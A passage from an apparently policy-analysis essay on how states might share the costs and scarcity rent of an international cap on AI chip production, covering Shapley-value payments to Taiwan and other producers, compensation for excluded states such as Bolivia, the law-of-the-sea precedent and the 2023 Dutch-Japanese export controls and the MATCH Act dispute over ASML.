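Harstad warned that countries might search for new deposits to sell to the coalition. A chip fund that paid for idle capacity would face the same danger, because governments could build plants to be paid for not using them. The 2025 draft's limits on sales of chipmaking machines would help prevent this. Harstad also pointed out that a country could sell a deposit and then nationalise it, and suggested leasing instead. For chips, this would mean paying each year after inspectors had counted that year's output, so a state that broke the cap would lose its next payment.

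### Dividing the gain by the Shapley value

The participation condition gives the smallest payment that each state would accept, but not how the parties would share the rest of the gain from a cap. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, proposed a rule for such problems in 1953. Under his rule, each party's share is the average value it adds when it joins those already in the group, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

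Suppose a cap is worth 100 and needs the agreement of the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. It is worth nothing until the fifth state joins, so the last to join gets credit for all 100. Each state comes last in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so its share is 20. Excluded states add nothing in any order, so they get nothing.

Now suppose that a cap is worth 100 with the excluded states and 70 without them, perhaps because they could host chip production or buy smuggled chips. Counted as one party, they add 30 if they join after all five producing states and nothing otherwise. They join last in one-sixth of the possible orders, so their share is 5. The five producing states divide the remaining 95 and get 19 each. The excluded states get only a sixth of the 30 because each producing state could also prevent that gain, and the rule divides it equally among all six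 parties.

If the excluded states instead negotiated as five regional blocs, and all five had to join before the extra 30 appeared, the rule would divide it equally among ten parties. The blocs would get 15 in total, and each producing state would get 17.

A Shapley share is a share of the whole benefit, and some states would already get much of that benefit as greater safety. A state's payment is therefore its share minus what it gains anyway. The table uses the earlier five-party case, with an invented gain or loss for each party.

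| State | Gain before any payment | Smallest payment needed to sign | Shapley share | Payment that gives the Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | 0 | 20 | −40 |
| China | 40 | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Taiwan | −5 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| South Korea | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Netherlands | 5 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 5 | 100 | 0 |

The participation condition requires a single payment of 5 to Taiwan. The Shapley division moves 60 from the United States and China to the other three. Both amounts are for the same agreement and assume that every signature is necessary.

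### Whether power should earn money

The Shapley division ignores need. It gives the Netherlands, one of the world's richest countries, a fifth of the gain and Bolivia nothing. If the parties applied it to the scarcity rent, the states with the strongest position in the chip industry would also collect most of the money from limiting the industry.

A defender of payment can reply that the parties are buying consent, so they must pay what the seller requires, whatever they think it deserves. If the cap averted a catastrophe, Bolivia would be safer too, and paying Taiwan might be the only way to make that happen. This reply is convincing for the 5 that Taiwan needs in the table, but it does not justify the other 55 that the Shapley division moves. Those 55 would go to states that could have signed for less, and their only claim to the extra would be that they had the power to refuse.

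They might still get it. Each of the five can tell the others that the cap is worth nothing without its signature. If all five demanded the full value, they would claim 500 in total with only 100 to share. Economists call a party that delays its consent to get a larger payment a holdout. In Harstad's model, a coalition pays an outside country twice as much for its deposits when the country makes the final offer as when the coalition does, provided that harm rises in proportion to emissions. When the country makes the final offer, it takes the whole gain from the deal, and countries have less reason to join the coalition.

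The negotiators could reduce this problem by fixing a formula before anyone signs, such as repaying every producing state's audited losses on equal terms. They could also limit the number of states with a veto. Scher and colleagues would require only a few parties to agree to rule changes, although they expect that other states with specific leverage over AI development may later join the Executive Council. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have no formal veto at the start, but they would still own the plants and machines.

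Holdouts also lose leverage as their customers find alternatives. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) attributes power over a chokepoint to market share, switching costs, inventories, and the time needed to test new suppliers and build capacity. A government that refused for years would give others a reason to develop other suppliers. But the 2025 draft would restrict sales of chipmaking machines even between members, which would slow that development and help the holdout keep its leverage.

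Threats could also work against a holdout. Akimitsu cites a 2026 model by Clayton and colleagues in which a dominant state coordinates threats across several economic relationships to extract concessions. For example, Washington could link South Korea's demands over memory chips to the country's access to the American car market.

The Shapley shares depend most on whether every signature is necessary. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands each control a chokepoint, so any one of them could in principle hold down world output even if the other two objected. If the cap works as soon as the United States, China and any one of the three have joined, Taiwan adds value only when it joins third, after the two large powers and before the other two producers. This happens in 4 of the 120 possible orders, so Taiwan's share falls from 20 to about 3.3, while the United States and China get 45 each.

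The true figure probably lies between 3.3 and 20. Taiwan could cut output at once, but South Korea would have to consider competition from Micron, and Dutch machines already installed would keep running for some time. A state that enforced the cap alone would also damage its neighbours' industries, and might want payment for that.

### Producers who gain anyway

Payment is hard to justify if producers profit from the cap, as they do in the invented market when the cap is moderate and they keep the scarcity rent. Harstad noted that the payment a coalition owes could even be negative, because a country may be glad to give up some deposits if it expects the price of the rest to rise. His co-authors expected the same of oil companies. *Strengthening the Paris Agreement by supply-side climate policies*, their Atlas of Science summary for general readers, suggests that groups that have worked to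 undermine climate policy might support a treaty that limits supply.

The gain from chip scarcity may not go to the states whose consent is in doubt. An oil exporter owns the oil and collects the higher price, but a chip designer may collect the whole price increase while the foundry and the memory maker lose. Paying Taiwan and South Korea can therefore make sense even when the chip industry as a whole gains.

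Paying the United States is much harder to defend. If American buyers paid 71 per cent of the $90 billion levy, in line with the five largest American owners' share of the world's AI computing power, they would contribute about $64 billion, and the international fund would send $36 billion back to restore Nvidia's profit. The fund would be moving money from American cloud companies to Nvidia. Washington could compensate Nvidia out of its own taxes instead, and the fund would then owe producers $24 billion rather than $60 billion. That would leave $66 billion for other uses, but American companies would have paid most of the levy, and Washington would have to consider averting the danger worth the expense.

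The American government would also give up revenue that it can collect without a treaty. According to Taipei Times (2026), President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips in January 2026, and the United States collects it when Taiwanese-made H200s pass through the country on their way to China. A common levy would have to replace this income or be added to it, and Taiwan could reasonably ask why it should accept less from an agreement than the United States already takes alone.

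### What Taiwan would want instead of money

Many Taiwanese believe that making the world's most advanced chips helps protect the island. The United States needs the chips, so it has a strong interest in preventing China from seizing or blockading Taiwan. People call this the silicon shield. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that closer cooperation on AI could strengthen the shield. Nobody can test the idea without a crisis, but it shapes what Taiwan's government is willing to sell.

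Washington is already trying to reduce its dependence on Taiwan. The Trump administration wants American plants to meet 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, and the Stimson Center reports that the pressure has damaged Taiwanese trust in the United States. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, considers a 20 per cent American share of advanced chips realistic by 2036, according to heise online's *Chip Manufacturing*. Under the trade agreement of January 2026, a company with working American plants may import 1.5 times their output from Taiwan without tariffs, The Decoder reported, so TSMC would need 40 per cent of its capacity in the United States before all its exports from Taiwan were exempt.

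A cap could speed up this shift. Suppose that American plants make 1.2 million of the 6 million chips in the invented market and Taiwan makes the other 4.8 million. If a cap of 3 million took effect and Washington kept its own plants full, Taiwan would make 1.8 million. World output would fall by half, but Taiwan's would fall by more than three fifths, and its share would drop from 80 per cent to 60. A fund could repay the lost profit, but the United States would still depend less on Taiwan.

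Taiwan might therefore care more about a guaranteed share of the permitted output than about cash. With 80 per cent of the permits, it would make 2.4 million chips under the cap, and each would matter more to buyers because chips would be scarcer. In return, Washington would have to abandon much of its plan to make chips at home.

A fixed share might not preserve the shield. If the agreement also banned large training runs, the United States might care less about advanced chips, even if Taiwan made all of them. Taiwan has also been wary of money that comes with conditions. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, called the terms of American subsidies for its Arizona factory "unacceptable", according to Fortune (2023). Payments from a fund whose budget China could veto would be even less secure.

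The obvious substitute for Taiwan's silicon shield is a firmer American promise to defend the island. But China would also have to sign any agreement limiting chips, and it is unlikely to accept one that includes such a promise.

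## The case for paying excluded states

Bolivia has no chip plants to leave idle, so it cannot ask for payment in return for limiting production, as Taiwan can. Leaving aside any power to evade a cap, its claim to the scarcity rent is moral and can rest on three arguments. The compensation argument is that excluded states lose access to computing through a rule that other states wrote, so those other states should compensate them. The common ownership argument is that the rent exists only because governments restricted production, so it belongs to the public and not to the producers. The argument from need is that a dollar does more good in a poor country than in a rich one.

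These arguments lead to different ways of dividing the money. Suppose three hypothetical states account for the 900,000 chips that excluded states bought in the uncapped market, and a fund has $20 billion to divide among them, roughly what they lose under a cap of 3 million chips. Under compensation, each state's share depends on how many chips it used to buy. Under common ownership, every person gets the same amount. Under need, people with lower incomes get more. In this example, payments are inversely proportional to income, so someone on $1,000 a year gets 20 times as much as someone on $20,000.

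| State | People (millions) | Income per person | Chips bought before the cap | By loss ($ billion) | Equal per person ($ billion) | By need ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 100 | $1,000 | 45,000 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 16.4 |
| Middle | 60 | $3,000 | 180,000 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Rich | 40 | $20,000 | 675,000 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 |

Compensation sends three quarters of the money to the richest state because it was the best customer. That rule would favor the United Arab Emirates over Bolivia.

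Most published support for paying poorer states concerns the benefits of AI in general rather than the rent from a cap. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) sort the motives for sharing those benefits into three groups in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Some people want faster growth and development in poorer countries, some want those countries to control their own technology, and some want to advance the interests of leading AI states or win cooperation on safety. Dennis and colleagues say the first two could be described as altruistic. The compensation argument differs from both because it treats the money as a debt.

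### Compensation for a rule that others made

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) comes closest to the compensation argument. He proposes that the United States and its allies lead an agreement in which members regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and use tools such as export controls on chips to stop outsiders from undercutting them. Sharing the benefits, he writes, "compensates states for the costs associated with safety regulation and nonproliferation". The states that gain most from AI would have to contribute. Recipients could choose among several forms of help, including subsidised use of advanced models, training at home and cash. He wants recipients to have a leading part in designing the programme, because some people in the Global South feel that similar programmes at the International Atomic Energy Agency have fallen short of their promises.

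O'Keefe's programme would favour states that join. A cap on chips would raise prices for members and non-members alike, and the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would also set a presumption against selling any AI chips to non-members. A state that never signed could therefore receive the least despite losing the most.

Other drafts contain weaker commitments. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the same limit as in the 2025 draft. Article VII commits the parties to collaborate in good faith on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. It specifies no sum, fund, formula or deadline, so a party could attend meetings, pay nothing and claim to have complied.

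It is also hard to justify paying Bolivia before Amazon on grounds of compensation. In the invented market at a cap of 3 million, the levy raises $90 billion, while losses total about $195 billion. If the fund repaid every loser at the same rate, each would get about 46 cents on the dollar. About $53 billion would go to buyers outside the excluded states (mostly American technology companies), $28 billion to producers and $9 billion to excluded states.

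Bolivia differs from Amazon in that its government would have had no power to approve or block the cap. Washington would have agreed to the cap, and under the 2025 draft it could have vetoed one, so Amazon can complain to its own government. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). She also objected that these countries receive standards they had too little part in writing. She was asking for a say in the rules, but a state that gets no say has a better claim to money.

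Under the 2025 draft, a state that refused to sign the agreement would probably lose the right to buy AI chips. If Bolivia later signed, that would show only that joining was better than staying out. Its signature would count as consent that ends its complaint only if it could have refused without losing anything.

### What a state without chips can lose

Africa and Latin America have 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and more than a quarter of its people. If they bore 3 per cent of buyers' losses under a cap of 3 million, they would lose about $4 billion between them. A sceptic could say that they lose hardly anything, and that even $4 billion is too high an estimate. Demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply in 2026 without any cap, so poorer buyers were already waiting behind richer ones.

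The best reply is that poor countries tend to adopt a technology late, after its price has fallen, as they did with mobile phones. A cap would keep the price from falling, so most of their loss would come in later years. But this claim is as hard to limit as the producers' claim to expected growth, because someone would have to decide how many years of growth to count. If excluded states had been buying 30 per cent more chips each year, their purchases would have grown from 900,000 to 3.3 million after five years, more than the whole world could make under the cap.

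Another baseline is the computing power that these states would have if everyone in the world had an equal share. They never had that much, so the cap didn't take it from them. Anyone who uses this baseline to justify compensation is therefore arguing for common ownership.

States without chips can also be hurt by the price of AI services, which most people use over the internet. Dennis and colleagues calculated that in early 2025 a ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month cost at least 20 per cent of the average annual income in low-income countries. A developer who sent a leading model a million tokens (fragments of text) a month and received a million back paid about $18, which was 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. These prices were falling fast, and a cap would probably slow or reverse the fall.

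The loss from delayed AI gains could be much larger than the loss on chips. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that AI could enlarge Sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4 per cent over the next decade under the right conditions, Dunya News reported. The region's output is roughly $2 trillion a year, so the gain would reach about $80 billion a year by the end of the decade. If a cap delayed a quarter of that, the region alone would miss out on $20 billion a year, as much as all excluded states lose on chips in the invented market. Nobody knows whether the true fraction is a quarter or close to zero. Models that anyone can download would remain available, and Dennis and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries had already downloaded them hundreds of millions of times.

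### Whether a safer world is payment enough

Bolivia could gain far more from the added safety than it loses from the cap. Suppose the cap costs Bolivia $200 million a year, and its government values each of its roughly 12 million lives at $500,000, or $6 trillion in all. The cap is then worth the cost to Bolivia if it lowers the yearly chance of a disaster that kills everyone by 1 in 30,000. Anyone who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify a cap probably believes a cap would reduce the risk by more than that. Dennis and colleagues add that the harm from misused AI would cross borders and could be worse in poorer countries, which have fewer resources to respond.

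The safety gained from a successful cap is a strong argument against the idea that the cap would leave excluded states worse off overall. But it applies equally to Taiwan, whose 23 million people would also be safer. If safety cancels Bolivia's moral claim to compensation, it also cancels Taiwan's, and Taiwan's only remaining basis for payment is its power to refuse the cap.

A gain in safety also doesn't settle who should bear the losses. If a government builds a dam that protects a valley but floods one farm, a farmer who still lives there is safer too, but most people would expect the government to pay him for the land. He can point out that his neighbours got the same protection without losing their fields. Bolivia could make the same argument about a state that kept its data centres.

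Some governments would not accept that the cap makes them safer. President Trump has dismissed concern about AI risks as a "hoax", according to Dunya News. A government that agreed with him would see the cap only as a loss and would not accept safety as payment.

### Whether producers own the rent

The American economist Henry George argued in 1879 that landowners have no right to the rise in land values that a growing town creates around them. Governments reason similarly when they limit who may use a radio frequency, auction the licences and keep the proceeds for the public. In the invented market, a production cap would raise the price of a chip from $40,000 to $70,000 without Nvidia or TSMC improving it. On this view, the extra $30,000 belongs to whoever imposed the restriction, or to everyone it affects.

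Producers can reasonably reply that the chip is worth $70,000 to a buyer only because they spent decades and enormous sums learning to make it. Patents are also public restrictions that raise prices, and the law lets inventors keep the money. But legislators grant patents to reward invention, whereas the parties to a cap would limit output to avert a danger, and the higher price would be a side effect. The levy would also leave producers the $20,000 margin that rewarded their invention before the cap.

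Producers would still lose sales, and at a cap of 3 million they could claim $60 billion of the $90 billion levy as compensation, on the same grounds as Bolivia. The other $30 billion would leave them richer than before the cap, so they could claim it only if they owned the rent. The case against producers' ownership is therefore strongest for the $30 billion, and excluded states can claim that money without denying that TSMC has lost something.

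Public ownership of the rent does not settle which countries' people should share it. The parties to the cap could say that they created the rent and will share it among themselves. UN Secretary-General António Guterres takes a wider view of AI as a whole. He told the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that "AI must belong to everyone", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*. If everyone owned the rent equally, the $90 billion would be about $11 per person. Bolivia would receive about $130 million and China about $15 billion, so common ownership alone would make China, a producing state, one of the two largest recipients, along with India.

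Russia has put a related idea to a vote at the UN. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, voted 79 to 57 for a Russian draft resolution that opposes the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations and calls for wider access for developing nations, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and Russia is a target of American chip controls. Sputnik counted 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, gave 47 and reported objections from the United States and the European Union. The Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, has more than 130 members, so over 50 of them did not vote for the draft. Some may have disliked the sponsor more than the text,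 but the vote is poor evidence that developing countries are united behind the demand.

### The law of the sea

The Group of 77 was more united about the deep seabed, the best-developed example of common ownership in international law. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the ocean floor beyond national borders should be the heritage of all humanity. Companies hoped to mine it for nodules, lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Developing countries took up Pardo's idea, and the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the area and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind". Article 140 requires the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, to provide for equitable sharing of the financial benefits, with particular consideration for the interests and needs of developing states.

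Article 82 is a closer parallel to chips. It applies where a coastal state's continental shelf extends more than 200 nautical miles from shore. The Convention confirms the state's exclusive right to the oil and minerals there, and in return the state pays part of the value of production through the Authority, which distributes it to the parties. The state pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site, then 1 per cent in the sixth year, rising by one point a year to 7 per cent in the twelfth, where the rate stays. For an oil field producing $1 billion a year, the state would pay $10 million in the sixth year and $70 million a year from the twelfth. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral pays nothing. A chip treaty could treat TSMC's home state in the same way, confirming its right to produce chips in return for a share of what that right becomes worth.

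The word "equitable" has been harder to turn into a formula. The Authority's Finance Committee has studied formulas that start from each state's population and adjust for income per person. In general form, a state's share is proportional to its population divided by its income per person raised to a power η. A higher η favours poorer states more. At η = 0 every person gets the same amount, as in the common ownership column of the table above, and η = 1 gives the need column. At η = 0.5 the poor state would get $13.9 billion, the middle one $4.8 billion and the rich one $1.2 billion. Delegates who agree that the money belongs to humanity can therefore still disagree about how to divide most of it.

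The Convention also promises help to developing countries whose own mines lose export income because of seabed minerals. Under a 1994 agreement that changed the terms to satisfy industrial states, this help must come from whatever the Authority has left after covering its own costs. The agreement also dropped the original limit on seabed output and the compulsory transfer of mining technology. The United States still has not ratified the Convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under American law, outside the treaty.

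By the end of 2025 the International Seabed Authority had shared out no mining revenue, because commercial mining had not begun, and the shelf payments had not started either. This is weak evidence that states would refuse to share money from chips, since the seabed regime has never had any money to share. A cap on chips would produce revenue in its first year. The American refusal to join the seabed regime is more worrying, because the United States would be the largest source of the chip levy.

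### Where the money does more good

The argument from need is that a dollar is worth more to a poorer person, which requires no theory of ownership and no baseline. If a dollar's value to a person is inversely proportional to their income, it is worth about 50 times as much to someone on $1,145 a year, the World Bank's ceiling for a low-income country in 2023, as to someone on $60,000. O'Keefe calls it "a moral imperative" to use AI's economic gains to lift the whole world economy, and adds that doing so would serve American security by offering an alternative to Chinese development aid.

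Need would justify sending the poor money from any source, so it doesn't explain why the money should come from chip rents. Supporters can reply that the rent is unusually easy to give away, since the cap creates it anyway and no one's budget depends on it yet. Dennis and colleagues describe a similar reason for the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies promise part of any enormous future profits, which costs them little while those profits are hypothetical. OpenAI's history shows the limit of this argument. The company began with a cap on investors' returns, but by the time Dennis and colleagues wrote, news reports said that it planned to abandon the structure to attract investment.

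The sums under discussion at the UN are small. In New Delhi, Guterres asked for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. He said this was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. In the invented market, a levy at a cap of 3 million would raise $3 billion in 12 days.

Even so, the fund has moved slowly. In July, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that the UN would not set it up before September and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, 2026). In late November, at an AI safety summit hosted by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown, Guterres was still referring to a fund he had proposed (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). The UN's network for building AI skills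 had reached 27 centres by then. Earlier pledges outside the fund were smaller. Dennis and colleagues count $100 million from an American partnership for AI in developing countries, and about $100 million for Africa from Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners.

AI gets wide attention at the United Nations, so inattention does not explain the lack of a worldwide levy on chips. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly's opening debate in 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the centre, which is part of New York University, also reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A worldwide levy on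 American-designed chips would be global governance by almost any definition.

### Whether the money would reach people

Dennis and colleagues see cash as the most flexible thing to share. Recipients can spend it on AI or on anything else, while a gift of chips or model access helps only people with electricity, internet connections and training. But under a cap on chips, cash cannot give a country its own AI industry. If excluded states spent their payments on chips, they would bid against other buyers for a fixed supply and push up the price. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two campaign groups, want a "Global South-led AI paradigm" (*Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026), which cash payments would not provide.

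Paying governments is simple, but the money can go missing or go to political allies. The alternative is to pay people directly, which some charities already do on a smaller scale. Dennis and colleagues warn that outsiders would then decide how to use large sums inside another country. Direct payment would at least make the amounts easy to check. Divided among the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, $20 billion would give each about $29 a year, roughly 13 days' income for someone living on $2.15 a day. That would be a real help, but far from enough to end poverty.

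Rich countries' record on aid gives little reason to expect even this. Dennis and colleagues point out that in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income. A levy could do better because national parliaments would not have to vote on it every year. But it would still depend on the states that collect it, and Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around shared benefits can end up more vulnerable than before if those benefits stop. Under the 2025 draft, either Washington or Beijing could block a renewal of Bolivia's payments.

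## Whether producers' consent can be had without payment

Taiwan's claim and Bolivia's both assume that a cap would bring in money to distribute. On a third view, the producing states would limit output without payment, because they want to keep buying AI chips and fear what would happen if they refused. Although these states supply the chip industry, none of them can make an accelerator alone. The Netherlands builds the lithography machines, but it buys its accelerators from an American company whose processors are made in Taiwan.

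### Access and sanctions in the draft agreement

In their 2025 draft agreement, Scher and colleagues expect most governments to sign once they understand the danger. The coalition would offer reluctant governments benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and could turn to economic sanctions if those weren't enough. Article I allows only members to own or operate chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A state that stayed out would lose that right and might also face "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes.

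A threat can replace a payment in the participation condition. If a state faces a penalty P for refusing, it signs when B + T + P is at least L, where B is its safety benefit, T its payment and L its loss from the cap. In the earlier example, Taiwan needed a payment of $5 billion a year, so a believable threat to cost it $5 billion a year would have the same effect. The threat would also be cheaper, because it would never have to be carried out if it worked, while the payment would be due every year.

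But the other states have to be willing to carry out their threat. Suppose they threatened to cut off Taiwan's plants from foreign machines, software and maintenance. In the earlier example, American plants made 1.2 million chips, and a cap of 3 million left 1.8 million for Taiwan. If the Taiwanese plants stopped, the combined gain of buyers and producers would fall from $195 billion a year to about $89 billion. Taiwan would bear $9 billion of the loss and everyone else about $97 billion, in a dispute over $5 billion. A coalition that wanted fewer chips might mind the loss less, but Taiwan would more readily believe a threat to put a tariff on its other exports.

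Governments that were alarmed enough about AI could consent without threats or payments. If Taiwan's government valued each of its 23 million lives at $500,000, as in the earlier calculation for Bolivia, a loss of $15 billion a year would be worth accepting if the cap lowered the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill everyone by about 1 in 770. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is about 0.5 per cent a year. The cap would have to remove only about a quarter of that risk. But they concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to halt AI development. Their plan works only if leaders have changed their minds by the time they negotiate.

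The draft's penalties also fit a production cap poorly. Article XII allows protective actions against activities aimed at developing superintelligence. A government that let its factories exceed the cap to sell more chips to banks and hospitals would break the agreement, but it would be hard to argue that it was building superintelligence. The Executive Council could call for sanctions or order the state to give up AI hardware, and the loss of hardware would hurt a state that uses many chips more than one that mainly makes them.

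### Chips only for certified states

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that relies more on access to chips than on threats. It is modelled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. An international agency would check whether each state regulated its largest AI projects properly, and members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that passed. A state that failed could bring its rules into line and try again. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take an active part.

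Belfield argues that the refusal to sell would remain effective because advanced chips go out of date within months or years, so a state could not rely on a stockpile. The rule would leave most of the chip trade alone, since he and his co-authors estimated that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are of this kind. Producing states would want to enforce it because they would have their own AI rules and would not want a "compute haven" with weaker rules to undercut them, as tax havens do. He accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and that states might resent it as another division between those allowed to hold a dangerous technology and those not. Large buyers with little AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could be among the states that resent it.

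His agreement would cost producers far less than a cap, because they could make as many chips as they liked and sell them all to certified states. Suppose uncertified states bought 600,000 of the 6 million chips in the invented market. The foundry, which earns $5,000 a chip, would lose $3 billion a year if nobody else bought those chips, and nothing if other customers were already waiting for them. Under a cap of 3 million chips, it would lose $15 billion a year.

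The real market had such a queue in November 2026, when Washington barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rules might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rules would not affect the company's total revenue because so many other orders were waiting. A cap would make the queue longer, but Nvidia would not be allowed to fill those orders.

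### How the Netherlands and Japan joined the export controls

The best evidence for unpaid consent comes from the American effort to keep advanced chipmaking out of China. In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped American firms from selling Chinese companies the equipment for advanced chips. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, explains why this could not work for long without allies. China would probably have needed decades to replace the American machines by itself, but with Dutch or Japanese help it could have recovered in a year or two. Firms from those two countries made more than 99 per cent of the world's main lithography machines in 2019. Either government could have ruined the policy, much as Taiwan could ruin a cap.

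In late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China and to stop their firms from filling the gap left by American firms. CSIS mentions no payment, but it describes several things that made the request easier to accept. American firms had given up their own sales first, so Washington was asking its allies to accept a loss that American firms had already taken. The Americans kept the talks secret, which lowered the risk of Chinese retaliation. In December 2022 they had also put China's leading lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, on a trade blacklist, which made it harder for a future competitor of the Dutch and Japanese firms to buy foreign parts. And the Dutch had already stopped licensing EUV machines for China in 2019, so the most important restriction cost them no additional sales.

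Washington could also threaten to use its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods that foreign firms make with American technology. Taiwan had publicly promised to support the rule's use. The governments never published the terms, so outsiders don't know whether the Americans used this threat against the Dutch or the Japanese, or made them private promises.

The American government gave South Korean and Taiwanese firms that owned chip factories in China one-year exemptions to keep buying American equipment for those factories. Alan Estevez, the official responsible, said in February 2023 that the longer-term answer would probably be "a cap on the levels that they can grow to in China", meaning a limit on how advanced their chips could become. Washington gave up little by granting the exemptions, because allied factories were not its target, and it could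 press for concessions at each renewal.

Exemptions would be much more expensive under a fabrication cap. An exemption from a cap is a permit to make more chips, and at a cap of 3 million each permit would be worth $30,000. Exempting South Korea would be another way of paying it. The parties would also have to let total output rise or take the chips out of another state's share.

### The dispute over ASML

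The 2023 restrictions do not seem to have cost ASML much. China's share of its equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Chinese firms bought many deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that the Dutch government still mostly allowed ASML to sell. China's share of revenue fell to 19 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. The Dutch agreed to the restrictions just before a boom, though ASML might have sold even more without them.

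The American Congress is now considering a bill that would cost ASML far more, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which senators from both parties introduced in April 2026. It would cover most of the DUV machines that ASML can still sell to China. According to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, Washington would first negotiate with its allies, then decide after 150 days, or 240 with an extension, whether they had adopted comparable restrictions. If they had not, and more delay would harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign machines itself. Repairs, software updates and technical help for machines already in certain Chinese factories would need American licences, which officials would normally refuse.

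The ban on servicing would hurt both sides most. Without maintenance, Chinese factories would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). If Taiwan's plants are similar, the Dutch could enforce a cap on them in about the same time. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and its operating income by 16 to 17 per cent. Based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the lost revenue would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion a year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk from the whole bill at up to $9 billion.

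The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November. Tom Berendsen, the foreign minister, told reporters in Beijing that the government was trying to stop it from passing, Zhang reports. Rob Jetten, the prime minister, called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner also objected, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The outlet is Chinese state media with an interest in the quarrel, but its account agrees with the others. The Dutch object partly because of money, but the government also says that decisions about Dutch exports belong to the Netherlands, and it prefers to judge licences case by case.

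In early December 2026 Congress was deciding whether to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. American toolmakers would lose sales as well, and Applied Materials earns an even larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, so Washington can again say that it is bearing the cost itself. If the act passes and the Dutch comply, that will show that the United States can impose a serious loss on a producing state without compensating it. So far the Dutch have agreed when they would lose little and resisted when ASML, their largest technology company, would lose about a seventh of its revenue. That is only one country's record, but the foundry in the invented market would also face a large loss, because halving the output of accelerators would halve its profit on them.

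### Taiwan's trade deal and the Pax Silica coalition

Washington has put pressure on Taiwan mainly through tariffs, and the trade agreement of January 2026 offers relief from them in return for production in the United States. If TSMC made a fifth of its chips there, the allowance of 1.5 times its American output would let it import another 30 per cent of its total output duty-free. The concession costs the American government only tariff revenue. But the agreement only moves production, which is a much smaller request than cutting it because TSMC can still sell everything it makes. Even that involved money, since Washington had also offered TSMC subsidies for its factory in Arizona.

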